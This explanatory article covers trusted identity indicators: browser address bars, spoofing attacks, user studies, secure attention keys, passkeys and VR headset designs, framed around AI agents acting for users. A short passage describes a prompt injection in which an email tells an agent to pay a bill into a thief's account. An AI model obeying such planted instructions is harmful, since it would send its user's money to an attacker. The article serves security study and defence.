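# Trusted identity indicators for AI agents and the example of the browser address bar

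## What the browser's own frame does and why a page cannot imitate it

A web browser reserves a strip of its window to show which site the user has open. No page can draw in that strip, so the owner of a fake bank site cannot change the address that visitors see there. AI agents now click, buy and edit files for the people who use them, and the question is whether a similar indicator can show users, and the sites an agent visits, who is acting and for whom.

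Engineers use the term "browser chrome" (distinct from the product Google Chrome) for the strip that holds the tabs, buttons and address bar. The content area is below it, and a page can draw whatever it likes there. *Inside look at modern web browser (part 1)*, from Chrome for Developers, explains that in Google Chrome one program, the browser process, controls the address bar and handles network requests and files, while separate renderer processes control what appears inside the tabs. A page's code runs in a renderer, so it can ask for a new page to load but cannot draw on the address bar.

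*The Line of Death* (Lawrence, 2017) takes its title from the name browser engineers had begun to use for this boundary. Eric Lawrence, then a Google Chrome engineer, had previously worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft. He starts from the premise that anyone who fully controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including the browser's own buttons and warnings. Users who trust only what is above the line should therefore be safe, and those who trust what is below it may "die". But nobody marks the line for users, and some of what is above it still comes from the site.

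The browser identifies the site's origin, which is the scheme, host and port of its address (for example, https, www.example.com and 443). *Security UX*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes the origin as the fundamental security boundary on the web. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains that browsers keep content from different origins apart so that the operator of a malicious site cannot interfere with an honest one. The name in the address bar comes from the same unit that the browser uses to decide which code may access which data.

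### From the click to the address

Suppose a user reading webmail clicks a link to https://bank.com. The browser looks up the host name in the domain name system, which maps names to servers, and opens an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 2)* describes this sequence step by step. The server presents a certificate, which ties a public key to the server's identity. The browser evaluates the certificate and sets up the encrypted session only with a party that holds the matching private key. An attacker who diverts the connection to another machine cannot complete this step without the bank's private key. Plain HTTP has no such check, and Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* warn that someone on the network may have altered the content, so that the domain no longer describes its true source.

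If the server redirects the browser to a different address, the browser makes a new request and keeps following redirects until it gets a page or an error, as Chromium's *Life of a Navigation* explains. It then picks a renderer for the new page, hands over the response and waits for confirmation that the new document exists. At that moment, which engineers call the commit, the browser process changes its security state to match the new document, and the address bar changes with it.

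Until the commit, the user who clicked the link still sees the webmail's address. An address typed by hand appears at once, because the user chose it. If the browser also showed a link's destination at once, an attacker's page could start a slow load of bank.com and meanwhile show a fake sign-in form under the bank's name. Chromium's *Navigation Concepts* describes one exception. When a link opens in a new, empty tab, the browser shows the destination before the commit, but removes it as soon as another page tries to access the tab. The timing is hard to get right. *Fix for URL spoof caused by deletion of speculative RFH* (clamy, 2017), a Chromium patch, closed a hole through which a site could falsify the displayed address by starting new navigations in an endless loop.

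### Four properties of the address bar

Suppose a bank's real site is at bank.com, and a thief registers bank-login.com and puts an exact copy of the bank's sign-in page there. Four properties of the address bar help protect the bank's customers from the thief.

Only the browser draws the address in the address bar. If pages could write there too, a thief who copied a bank's page could also display "bank.com" as its address. Outlook.com had this problem with a notice that told users a message came from a trusted sender. It placed the notice inside the message area, and Lawrence reports that phishers put their own version at the top of their messages.

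The browser also always shows the address. Ye, Smith and Anthony, in *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005), showed how a page could fake the address bar when browsers let pages hide it. They first tried to paint over the location bars of Netscape 4.75 and Internet Explorer 5.5, but failed. Hiding only some of the bars set off an alarm in certain Netscape configurations and left a noticeable gap in Internet Explorer. So they opened a new window with every bar switched off and filled the space with pictures of the missing bars. The buttons reacted to the mouse, and a lock icon appeared although there was no secure connection. This would be enough for the thief at bank-login.com to show a false address. Even if a browser stops pages from hiding its bars, a page can still contain a picture of an entire browser window.

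Ye and colleagues also stated the problem formally. When a browser loads a page P from a server A, it shows content(P), which the server supplies, and status(P, A), which the browser works out about the page and the connection. Spoofing means presenting a false identity, and it succeeds when server A can produce content that a person mistakes for the status of another server B. To prevent this, the browser must ensure that people, and not just the software, can always tell content from status. It must also never leave the status empty, because a forger could fill the blank space with a fake one. A trusted indicator is a sign of identity or state that the party it identifies cannot draw, hide or change.

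The address comes from what the browser has checked. The title and icon in the tab above it come from the site's owner, and the browser copies them without checking, so the thief can put "Bank: sign in" and the bank's logo there. If the address worked the same way, the browser itself would label the fake page bank.com. Parts of a web address are open to this abuse. The owner of bank-login.com, for example, can create a page at bank-login.com/bank.com. Chromium therefore advises developers to show only the origin wherever a user has to decide whether to trust a site, and never to cut into the registered part of the name, because "not-really-paypal.com" could be clipped to "paypal.com". Chrome shows some names in other alphabets in a coded form beginning with "xn--", so that lookalike letters can't be mistaken for Latin ones.

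The browser's frame does not tell the customer that bank-login.com has nothing to do with the bank. The thief owns that name, and the browser displays it correctly. The Chromium project acknowledges that the web's security model expects users to recognise that google.com belongs to a legitimate organisation and google-update.com does not. This is the largest gap in the design, and reserving more screen space for the browser would not close it.

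Finally, the address means the same thing on every site. A customer who has learned to read it at bank.com can read it at a shop or a hospital. If every bank designed its own badge, customers would have to remember which badge belonged to which bank, and a thief could invent one that nobody had reason to doubt. The address display is consistent across sites within one browser, but less so between browsers. People ask standards groups to specify what browsers must show outside the page, but the standards leave it open. *Why Browser Security UI Isn't Specified* (Russell, 2020) explains the reasons.

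### Where the frame gives way

In full-screen mode the page controls every pixel, so no boundary separates it from the browser's own frame. Browsers compensate by showing a bubble with a notice that the page is in full-screen mode and instructions for leaving it. According to Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, an attacker who covers the bubble leaves no trustworthy pixels on the screen. A version of Internet Explorer for Windows 8 gave pages the whole screen by design. Lawrence asked for a permanent badge in the bottom right corner with the site's origin and a lock, but Microsoft overruled him. One of the company's testers built a perfect copy of PayPal's site that intercepted even the gestures for showing the address and displayed fake indicators in response.

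Phones have the same trouble because they lack space. Chrome on Android hides the origin when the user scrolls down, and installed web apps show it once in the install dialog and then hide it. Lawrence thinks virtually no mobile operating system has trustworthy pixels, so any app can pass for another app or for the system itself. In The Register's *Chrome dev explains how modern browsers make secure UI just about impossible*, Sean Richmond of the security firm Sophos said phishing links were getting more hits on phones for this reason.

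On a desktop screen, too, the strip is too small for every browser prompt. A request to use the camera has to extend over the page, where a page could draw one just like it. Chrome for a time gave such prompts a small notch that crossed the line between the strip and the page, since no page can draw across it. The notch was subtle, the designers applied it inconsistently, and by version 70 it appeared to be gone. Some sites drew fake prompts because a user who clicks "Block" on a real one stops the site from asking again. A scammer can show a fake prompt as often as necessary and bring up the real one only after the user has clicked "Allow".

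A fake permission prompt cannot grant anything by itself, and Chromium considers it less dangerous than a real prompt with something laid over it. If bank-login.com could cover the origin in a genuine camera request with the words "bank.com", the user would give bank-login.com access to the camera while believing the request came from bank.com. Chromium's guidance also keeps text supplied by the site out of permission prompts, despite frequent well-meaning proposals to let sites explain their requests, because an attacker would use the same space to talk the user into agreeing.

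An attacker can also exploit timing by getting a user to click repeatedly on one spot, perhaps in a game, and making a prompt appear under the pointer just before the next click. Chromium's remedies are modest. They are to avoid having the Enter key accept a prompt by default and, where practical, to require two clicks in different places. Otherwise, the button is disabled at first, for about 500 milliseconds in small dialogs and three seconds in full-page warnings.

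Even the address bar can show a false address for a while, because in Chrome users also type in it. Lawrence describes an attack in which a page persuades the user to drag a link into the bar. If the user never presses Enter, the text stays in the bar, and the attacker changes the page to match it.

### The trusted path and the secure attention key

Ye and colleagues recognised this as the older problem of the trusted path, a channel between user and system that no untrusted program can imitate, read or alter. The glossary entry *trusted path*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that only the user or the system's security functions can activate the channel. NIST's guidance, as reproduced on the myctrl.tools page *Irrefutable Communications Path*, suggests that a system can make itself unmistakable through an area of the display that other applications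 cannot access, or through an identifier that nobody can spoof. The address bar relies on a reserved area. Ye and colleagues instead designed an identifier for the Mozilla browser, in which the borders of all windows switched between two styles in step and at random moments, so that a forger who could not predict the switches could not match them. In the prototype, however, certain warning windows froze all the other borders, which again gave a forger the chance to imitate them.

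In Windows, the user starts the trusted path by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes the threat as a malicious program that draws a copy of the sign-in box and collects the password. Windows counters it with a secure attention key, a key combination that always reaches the operating system. Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles sign-in, claims the combination at start-up, before any other program can. When the user presses the keys, Winlogon switches the screen to a separate desktop that it keeps for sign-in and other secure dialogs, according to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*. This hides any fake box on the ordinary desktop.

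Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005) reports that Jim Kelly, the security architect of Windows NT, looked for a key combination that no existing application used, and the only one he found was the one that rebooted the computer. A reader of that post objected that the keys protect only people who notice when a sign-in box appears without their having pressed them, and that most people will type a password into any box that looks right. Lawrence adds that such gestures confuse users and that designers tend to remove them.

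The address bar only carries information from the browser to the user. Ctrl+Alt+Delete also protects the user's reply, because the password goes to the operating system and no other program can read it. A user who has to approve an agent's next action needs both a true account of that action and a way to approve it that no other program can use.

### The parties when an agent acts

The address bar identifies one party, the site. More parties are involved when a user works through an agent, which here means an AI system that takes actions such as clicking, buying or editing files on the user's behalf. A principal is a party to whom people or systems attribute actions and permissions. It can be a user, a site, an agent, a company or a program.

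Suppose a customer of bank.com asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. The customer and the agent are both principals. When the agent presses the button to pay, it is the acting principal, meaning the one carrying out the action at that moment, and it acts for the customer. The customer's permission to pay this bill, and to do nothing else with the account, is a delegation, or a grant of limited authority.

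In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A thief might send the customer an email that tells any agent reading it to pay the bill into a different account. If the agent obeys, it sends the money through the real bank's website, and the address bar correctly shows bank.com throughout.

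## The address bar in use: what studies of its users found

The address bar protects a customer of bank.com only if the customer looks at it, understands it and leaves the site when the address is wrong. *The URLephant in the Room* (Stark, 2019) pointed out that many people rarely notice the address and don't know how to read it. Researchers have measured these failures since the mid-2000s, beginning with small laboratory studies.

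### Who looks at the address

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst studied phishing, the practice of luring people to fake sites to collect their passwords or other private details. They asked 22 university staff and students to judge on a laptop whether 19 websites were genuine. Seven were genuine, nine came from real phishing attacks, and the researchers had built the other three. The participants knew that some sites might be fake, which made them more alert than people usually are, but on average they judged only 11.6 of the 19 correctly.

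Five of the 22 participants judged sites only by the page itself, including its logos, its layout and whether its links worked. "I never look at the letters and numbers up there," one of them said. These five had the lowest scores in the study, between 6 and 9. Most of those who also read the address did significantly better, so the address bar helped people who used it. One man typed every address by hand into a second window, compared the two pages and got 18 right.

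Reading the address was little help when a fake site's name looked like the real one. The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, and only one person spotted the extra v. One of those fooled was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who checked every indicator the browser offered. Two people mentioned the page's animated bear, and one of them thought it would take a lot of effort to copy. The next most successful fake used Mozilla's language for building browser interfaces to draw a false address bar and lock around a PayPal page. It fooled 81% of participants.

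Participants also rejected legitimate sites. For example, 77% called a real page from the broker E*Trade a fake. The page had a plain design and was on another company's domain. A larger study, *Deceit and Deception*, found that the address affects people's judgement more than signs of encryption do. But people check whether the address seems to fit the page, so one like www-wellsfargo.com can still get a high rating.

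### A browser window drawn inside a page

A page can also contain a picture of a whole browser window. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested how well this works in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*. Suppose the thief from the earlier example, who owns bank-login.com, gets a customer to open a page there. The page draws what looks like a second browser window on top of the first, with its own title bar, buttons and an address bar that reads "https://bank.com". Below them is a copy of the bank's sign-in form. Whatever the customer types into the form goes to the thief.

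The browser's real address bar, which the thief has not altered, is still at the top of the screen and correctly shows bank-login.com throughout. The attack works if the customer reads the address in the drawn window and ignores the real one. This mistake is easy to make because many genuine sites open links in new windows.

Jackson and colleagues wrote a working imitation of Internet Explorer 7 in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Its lock icon opened false certificate details, and its phishing filter reported that the site was not suspicious. Users could click through pages in the fake window, close it and drag it around. They could not maximise it or drag it beyond the edge of the real page, because a page cannot draw outside its own area. In Windows XP, users could also detect the fake because it and the real window both appeared active, although only one window can be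 active at a time.

The study had 27 participants, most of them from the Seattle area. They first used the real sites of PayPal and the Bank of the West, and then classified 12 sites as genuine or fraudulent. The fake windows fooled 63% of participants and lookalike domain names fooled 48% when the browser gave no warning, but the researchers judged the two attacks equally effective. Only three people rejected all three fake windows they saw. Two of them had tried a feature that the imitation lacked, such as right-clicking, and the third distrusted every pop-up. None of the three gave the real address bar as the reason.

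Some of the fake windows had a blue frame although the computer's real windows were silver. This made no measurable difference, and most participants found the mismatch hard to see even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. The result counts against customisable interfaces as a defence. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Staikos (2007), a developer of the KDE desktop software, had argued that unless users examined the window closely, only an interface they could customise had any chance of stopping the attack. Jackson and colleagues thought a personal icon in the address bar might work better than a personal colour scheme.

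### Taking the clues away from a bank's customers

People who know they are looking for fakes may behave differently from people who are paying a bill. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, therefore gave ordinary online banking tasks to 67 customers of a single bank, mostly students. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them read that the doctor worried about the security of his password. As participants signed in repeatedly, software on the laptop removed signs of safety or added a warning, while keeping the connection to the bank secure.

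One of those signs was a picture the customer had chosen when signing up. Bank of America called its version SiteKey. The customer enters a user name on one page, and the next page shows the picture above the password box. A thief who copies the sign-in page should not know which picture to show, so a customer who sees the wrong picture, or none, should stop. The researchers did not name the bank they studied, but *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* presumes it was Bank of America.

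The researchers gave participants three clues, always in the same order. First, the "https" and the lock disappeared. Then a notice, with "maintenance" misspelt, replaced the picture and said the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally, a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7 advised them to close the site. The table shows how many entered their password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

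| Clue | Using their own account | Playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| "https" and lock missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 (92%) | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |

Across all three clues, people with their own money at stake behaved significantly more securely than the role players, so studies that rely on role play may make users look more careless than they are. Even so, almost nobody using a real account stopped when the picture was missing. The warning page stopped far more people, but the clues came in a fixed order and participants had already met the other two by then, so a direct comparison is unsafe.

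A thief could also get around SiteKey by passing the customer's user name to the real bank, collecting the picture and displaying it on the fake page. Bank of America nevertheless told customers that if they recognised their SiteKey, they would "know for sure" they were at the valid site. One participant in the study ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right picture.

### Company names in the address bar

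An ordinary certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, so the thief can get one for bank-login.com. From the mid-2000s, companies that issue certificates also sold a more expensive kind, called extended validation, after checking that the applicant was a legally registered business. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for these sites, and many browsers later showed the company's name beside the address. The name was meant to show customers which organisation they were dealing with, which is often unclear from a domain name.

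Jackson and colleagues designed their study mainly to test this feature. Participants who saw the green bar without an explanation did no better than those who never saw it, and none of them reported using the colour. Another group first read part of Internet Explorer's help file, and fake windows fooled them more often than they fooled the control group. The help file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers seem to have concluded that a site without a warning was safe. Phillip Hallam-Baker of VeriSign, which sold such certificates, took part in the same discussion as Staikos. He replied that the attack exposed a fault in Internet Explorer's display, not in the certificates.

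A study of 27 people with one early design could not establish whether users relied on the company name. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, had far more data because they worked at Google. For two weeks in January 2019, Google Chrome hid the name from 1% of the users of its standard release and kept another 1% as a control group, with millions of browsers in each. If people relied on the name, its absence should have made them more cautious. They submitted forms on 43.49% of visits without it and 43.45% with it, and they filled in saved credit cards, downloaded files and left pages at much the same rates too. Visits fell slightly at one of the 20 most popular sites with certificates that supplied a company name. People who saw the name opened the panel behind it more often, on 0.25% of page loads against 0.02%, but the larger target may have attracted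 accidental clicks.

All of these visits were to genuine sites, so the experiment could not measure how many people a real attack would have fooled. It also could not detect people who hesitated or entered a throwaway password. It simulated an attack in which everything except the company name looks right. A missing name might still raise suspicion when the address also looks odd.

The company names could also confuse or mislead users. Visitors to mint.com, a personal finance site, saw "Intuit Inc." One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm. Browsers showed a country code next to the name, so Thompson and colleagues asked 1,242 people in the United States and Britain about sign-in pages for PayPal or HSBC. Most of the pages had a wrong or missing code, but no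 more than 8% of people in any group remarked on the code.

The same researchers also surveyed 1,180 Americans, showing each a picture of Google's sign-in page with the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com. When asked which website it was, 85% answered Google and 13% identified it by its address. The 85% probably overstates how many missed the address, because a person asked to name a site may just read out its logo. Seven ways of displaying the address, most of which made "tinyurl.com" stand out, made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about signing in. Among those who explained how they felt, between 23% and 33% mentioned the strange address, depending on the design.

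### What browser makers changed

Apple's Safari dropped company names from the address bar in 2018. Chromium announced that Chrome 77 would move them to a panel that opens when the user clicks the lock. It said the names took up space, could confuse people and did not protect users as intended, but conceded that no single study had proved them useless or impossible to fix. Hofmann's *Intent to Ship* (2019) described the same change for Firefox 70. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave the planned release dates as 10 September 2019 for Chrome and 22 October for Firefox, and noted that most mobile browsers had never had room for the names.

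Chrome next replaced the lock with an icon that resembles a pair of sliders and opens the site's settings. Google explained the decision in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). According to the passage 9to5Google quotes, only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood what the lock meant. The lock shows that the connection is encrypted, but people took it to mean that the site was trustworthy, and nearly all phishing sites now have encrypted connections too. Thurrott reported that the change would reach computers and Android phones in September 2023, that the lock would disappear altogether on iPhones, and that Chrome would still mark unencrypted sites as insecure.

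Chrome thus gives less space to reassuring signs and relies more on warnings, as Thompson and colleagues had recommended. The older studies mostly support this. Jackson and colleagues found that a "suspicious page" warning cut the success of lookalike names from 48% to 11%, and that nobody accepted a site the browser had blocked outright. Warnings that people can dismiss with one click are weaker. When Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 participants a small certificate warning, 15 clicked "OK" without reading it. Google has continued in this direction. In *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections*, Kovacs (2026) reported new site warnings, analysis by Google's Gemini model, and detection of ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run harmful commands on their own computers.

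### Spoofing flaws in 2025 and 2026

These studies mostly assume that the real bar shows the correct address. *Address Bar Spoofing in Contemporary Web Browsers* (Ismael and Abdullah, 2025) describes 74 flaws that broke this assumption, which the researchers had found and reported since 2019. Opera's browsers had 12, Arc 10, Firefox and Safari 9 each, and Chrome 4. These figures partly reflect where the researchers looked. But Opera and Arc use the same engine as Chrome and had more flaws, which suggests that companies add flaws when they redesign the bar.

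The most common cause of a false address was a browser that changed the address too early. Chrome's rule of waiting for the commit is meant to prevent this. An attacker's page could send such a browser to a port at google.com that never responded, and the bar would show "google.com" above the attacker's page. Two entries in the public register of software flaws, CVE-2025-24128 and CVE-2025-43327, cover such cases in Safari. Firefox on phones had a different fault. It cut off the end of a long address, so users saw "accounts.login.google.com" but not the github.io domain that the page belonged to.

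In October 2026, *Two Characters Can Bypass Chromium's Phishing Defenses, Researchers Find* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described two characters that let lookalike domain names evade Chromium's checks. Later that month, *スマホ用ブラウザ「Sleipnir Mobile」に欠陥 偽のアドレスバーを表示されるおそれ* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported a flaw in Sleipnir Mobile, a Japanese browser for Android, that let a specially made page display a fake address bar.

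### Software that checks the origin

The address bar is still useful, even though only a minority of people read it. Those who do can warn the rest. An investigator can find a fake site's address in a victim's browsing history, even if the victim never noticed it, and ask the hosting company to take the site down. Browser makers can then add the address to the lists they use to warn users. Most importantly, the browser keeps its own record of each page's origin, which software can check without reading the screen.

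A password manager does this by storing the customer's password with the site where the customer saved it and offering to fill it in only there. It offers nothing at bank-login.com, however good the copy is. A fake window does not change this, because the page that contains it still belongs to bank-login.com. But the customer can still look up the password and paste it in. Jackson and colleagues also warned that a page could imitate the password manager's own window and steal the master password that unlocks it, so the manager needs a trusted path to its user.

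A passkey removes the password altogether. When the customer sets one up at bank.com, the customer's phone or computer creates a pair of keys for that domain. The bank receives the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the customer's encrypted passkey store. To sign in, the following happens:

1. The bank's server sends the browser a challenge, which is a random value that it has never used before.
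2. The browser checks the origin of the page that is asking, and allows it to use only passkeys that belong to its domain.
3. The customer approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The device signs a message that covers the challenge, the domain and the origin that the browser recorded.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the origin are the right ones.

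If the thief's page requests the bank.com passkey, the browser blocks the request because the page's origin is bank-login.com. The thief can fetch a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it on, as a thief could with the SiteKey picture, but cannot get the signature the bank requires. The customer does not have to notice anything and has no password to give away. Engineers call this kind of link a binding, meaning that the signature is valid only for the exact message the device signed, in this case one sign-in at one site.

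The same check should protect against many flaws in the bar's display. When a browser shows "google.com" too early, its internal record still lists the attacker's site. Ismael and Abdullah advise suspicious users to open the browser's developer tools and read the page's true origin there.

A passkey helps less if the bank still accepts a password as a fallback, because the thief can ask for that instead. A fake page can also ask for a card number or other personal details, which no passkey protects. And a passkey used only at sign-in does not protect against later actions, such as a payment that a prompt injection causes an agent to make at the real bank.com.

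## The VR headset: a browser with no frame

A customer wearing a virtual reality (VR) headset may have no address to read. Some websites offer a game, a shop or a tour that surrounds the wearer in three dimensions, and the browser window disappears while it runs. If bank.com opened a branch in VR, the thief at bank-login.com could build an identical one, and the customer couldn't tell them apart by looking.

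Websites show immersive content through WebXR, a standard from W3C, the consortium that sets many of the web's technical rules. WebXR lets a page draw on a headset and follow the movements of the wearer's head and hands, and it gives a site in immersive mode exclusive use of the display. A flat browser puts its own controls around the page or partly over it, but immersive content has no "outside", according to the privacy explainer from Immersive Web, the W3C group behind WebXR, because it fills every pixel the wearer sees. Full-screen mode on a computer has the same weakness, but there the browser can reasonably ask people to leave full screen before they go to another site. Leaving an immersive scene is jarring, and people who have to take the headset off may feel disoriented.

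### What the standard requires

W3C requires every browser that supports WebXR to have a trusted interface that the wearer can use but the page cannot. Pages must not be able to spoof this interface, which must show where a request or a piece of content comes from and be consistent across all immersive sites in that browser. If it relies on a secret shared with the wearer, a recording of the scene must not reveal the secret, which rules out a gesture that a camera could see.

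Unlike the address bar, this interface does not have to stay visible. A browser may pause the immersive scene and show its ordinary window only when it needs to ask the wearer something. For the rest of the session, the wearer sees no indication of the site's identity, so a forger can display a false one.

Unlike a page on a flat screen, a page in a headset receives data on the position of the wearer's head and hands, and could use it to work out what the wearer is typing on a virtual keyboard. W3C therefore requires the browser to hide or "blur" the immersive session while the wearer uses the trusted interface, and to choose between them based on whether movement data could reveal a password. The browser must also draw the interface separately from the page's graphics, so that the page cannot corrupt it or take a picture of it.

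*Look Before You Leap* (Hosfelt, Outlaw and colleagues, 2021) lists further requirements for consent. Permission should be easy to give on purpose and hard to give by accident. Wearers should be able to check and withdraw it later, and the browser should not show them too many prompts.

### A duplicate or a secret

Hosfelt and colleagues, who worked at Mozilla and The Extended Mind, designed ways to protect people who follow a link from one immersive site to another. At the time, users had to leave immersive mode, follow the link in the flat browser and go back in. If a site could draw the move between sites itself, it could show bank.com as the destination but take the user to bank-login.com. The browser should therefore interrupt, show the true destination and ask whether to continue. But a page that controls the display can also draw a copy of the browser's question.

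One defence is for the browser to keep a mark in the scene at all times. A page can draw a second mark but cannot remove the first, so a fake shows up as a duplicate. The browser must draw its mark on top of the page's picture, or the page could cover it, and people must learn to check for a second mark.

The other defence is to show the mark only when the browser prompts the user, and to make it a secret shared only between browser and user. A page cannot copy the secret if it has no way of capturing it, but the user must still remember it and notice when it is wrong.

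Hosfelt and colleagues turned these ideas into three designs:

- **Logo.** A logo stays at the wearer's feet or overhead, depending on the wearer's settings. When the wearer clicks a link or presses the back button, it moves to eye level beside the browser's question. If a page draws a fake at eye level, the real logo is still in its usual place.
- **Agent.** The browser gives each user a random avatar, which the user can customise. In this design "Agent" means a personal figure that the browser draws, not an AI. A link to another site takes the wearer to a room containing the avatar and two portals, one back to the current site and one to the new site. Anyone who has forgotten the avatar can see it on the browser's home page.
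- **Sigil.** This works like the Agent design, but with a random symbol that the user cannot change.

The avatar and the symbol resemble SiteKey, the picture that bank customers had to recognise. A thief could fetch a SiteKey picture from the bank, but the browser's secret should stay on the headset. A thief could still guess the secret, however. Some participants in the study worried that many people would customise their avatars in similar ways, in which case a page that showed everyone a popular avatar would fool some users.

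### The experiment with nine people

The researchers tested the designs with nine Oculus Quest owners, seven men and two women. The participants met a researcher in Mozilla Hubs, a virtual meeting space, although two had to join by computer because of technical problems. In the scenario, someone in a game sends them a link to a shop that sells tokens. The researcher explained each design and showed them still frames of the browser's question, either genuine or faked. For each frame, the participants described what they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to continue.

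The table gives the average ratings. A design works if people continue when the mark is genuine and stop when it is fake.

| Design | Genuine mark | Faked or missing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | 4.33 | Extra logo overhead 1.22; extra logo at the feet 1.56 |
| Agent (avatar) | 3.67 | Wrong colour 2.78; entirely wrong 1.67; loading symbol 1.22 |
| Sigil (symbol) | 4.13 | Wrong colour 2.44; entirely wrong 1.11; loading symbol 1.33 |

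An avatar of the right shape but the wrong colour fooled four of the nine participants, who rated it 4 or 5. None of the four rated their own avatar higher, and two rated it lower. The wrong-coloured symbol fooled three people. Participants soon forgot what their mark looked like, and one asked for a way to call up the real one for comparison.

With the Logo, people only have to count. One participant, who often hands the headset to children, thought it would be the easiest to explain, saying "anytime you see one, look for two." Six of the nine participants preferred the avatar, and the other three preferred the symbol. Hosfelt and colleagues still recommended the Logo, with better instruction for new users. All nine participants shared their headsets with other people, and someone who borrows a headset cannot know its owner's secret.

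Nine participants are too few to show how much better the Logo is. The researchers varied the order of the designs but not of the frames, so in the test everyone saw the wrong-coloured avatar before the genuine one. Participants had to remember their marks only for a short session, whereas people may leave a headset unused for weeks. Longer gaps would probably weaken the two secret marks more than the Logo.

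The Logo did well in a test where a researcher was asking participants what they saw, so they were already looking. At home, wearers would have to remember to glance at their feet or overhead whenever the browser's question appeared, and most people don't even read an address bar, which takes less effort.

SiteKey had failed because most bank customers carried on when a notice replaced their picture, and the loading symbol tested for the same weakness. In the headset study, people said they would wait or reload the page, and one pointed out that a mark stored on the device should have nothing to load. But the symbol was a still image, and several people did not recognise it until the researcher prompted them. No one was making a real purchase, either. The low ratings show that people can see why a missing mark is suspicious, but stopping when they are in a hurry is harder.

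### Attacks from inside the genuine site

Even a perfect mark would identify only the site. *Shadowed Realities* (Mukherjee, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) studies what advertisers and other outsiders can do once a genuine site lets their code into its scene. On an ordinary page, an advertisement usually runs in an iframe, a compartment that keeps its code away from the rest of the page. WebXR scenes have no equivalent, so an advertiser's code can track the wearer's movements and change objects that belong to the site.

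The researchers collected nine known attacks and devised five more. In one, the company that supplies a site's advertisements makes the real cursor transparent and draws a false one nearby. The wearer aims with the false cursor while the real one clicks on an advertisement, which earns the company money. In another, invisible shapes over a keypad record a PIN and pass it on to the real keypad, so everything appears to work. A site's owner can also cheat, for example by placing advertisements behind the wearer and generating clicks on them.

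One of the new attacks replaces the whole site. Code in an advertisement takes repeated screenshots of the scene and sends them to the attacker, who uses them to identify the page. The code distracts the wearer until they give up and leave immersive mode, then swaps the page for a replica the attacker controls. The flat browser window should be visible again by then, so its address bar could reveal a replica at a different address if the wearer reads it before re-entering immersive mode.

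For the main experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 100 people at their university and gave them Meta Quest 2 headsets. They built four applications (a game, a book, a shop and a travel tour) and added all 14 attacks to each one. They split the participants into five groups of 20. Four groups each faced one type of attack, and the fifth used versions without attacks. Every participant completed three sessions in one of the applications and learned the true purpose of the study only afterwards.

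Wearers could easily feel attacks that blocked their actions. The group that met these attacks rated the applications 2.95 on average for user-friendliness, compared with 4.75 for the group that met no attacks. The average was 4.30 among people whose clicks were diverted and 4.55 among those who had advertisements placed behind them. In written answers, only the group with blocked actions reported significantly more discomfort than the group that met no attacks. All four types of attack nevertheless achieved their aims in every kind of application.

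The researchers concluded that most people had not recognised the manipulation. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how little discomfort people reported, and someone may notice an odd cursor without thinking it worth writing down. Some attacks also succeeded because of how they were designed. For example, an advertisement that the software keeps behind the wearer will always be out of sight. Most participants were young and had technical training, so the results may not apply to other users.

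An indicator that correctly showed "bank.com" would not have helped against most of these attacks, because the wearer was on the right site and the wrong party was acting inside it. One remedy the researchers suggest is for sites to check isTrusted, a label browsers attach to every click that shows whether it came from the user or from a script, and reject the scripted clicks. This would stop an invisible keypad from pressing the real one, but it would not stop an attack that diverts a user's genuine click to an advertisement.

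### What headsets do now

In *Implement mid-session permission prompts*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, a contributor called kip proposed pausing the scene when a site asked for the camera or microphone. The permission prompt would need some protection against spoofing, such as a symbol agreed in advance. The entry listed nobody as assigned to the work.

Apple and Meta mostly rely on an exit that the site cannot block. W3C requires one, such as a reserved button or gesture that takes the wearer out of the scene and brings up the browser's trusted interface. On Apple's Vision Pro, the wearer can press the Digital Crown, a physical control on the headset, or make the gesture for the home view. In *Build immersive web experiences with WebXR*, Cannon (2024) explains that Safari also asks permission before an immersive session starts. The session then hides the browser window, and pressing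 the crown brings back the page that started it. The exit works like Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows, and it too protects only people who think to use it.

Meta's Quest headsets can show the flat browser over a running VR scene. According to *Give developers control over "overlay" browser* on GitHub, only the user can open or close this window, with a system gesture. A wearer who has just made the gesture so has good reason to believe the window is real. Developers have asked for a way to open it themselves, for instance to show a shopping page. If Meta agreed, wearers would get used to browser windows that open without being asked for, and a site could more easily pass off a drawing of a browser window as a real one.

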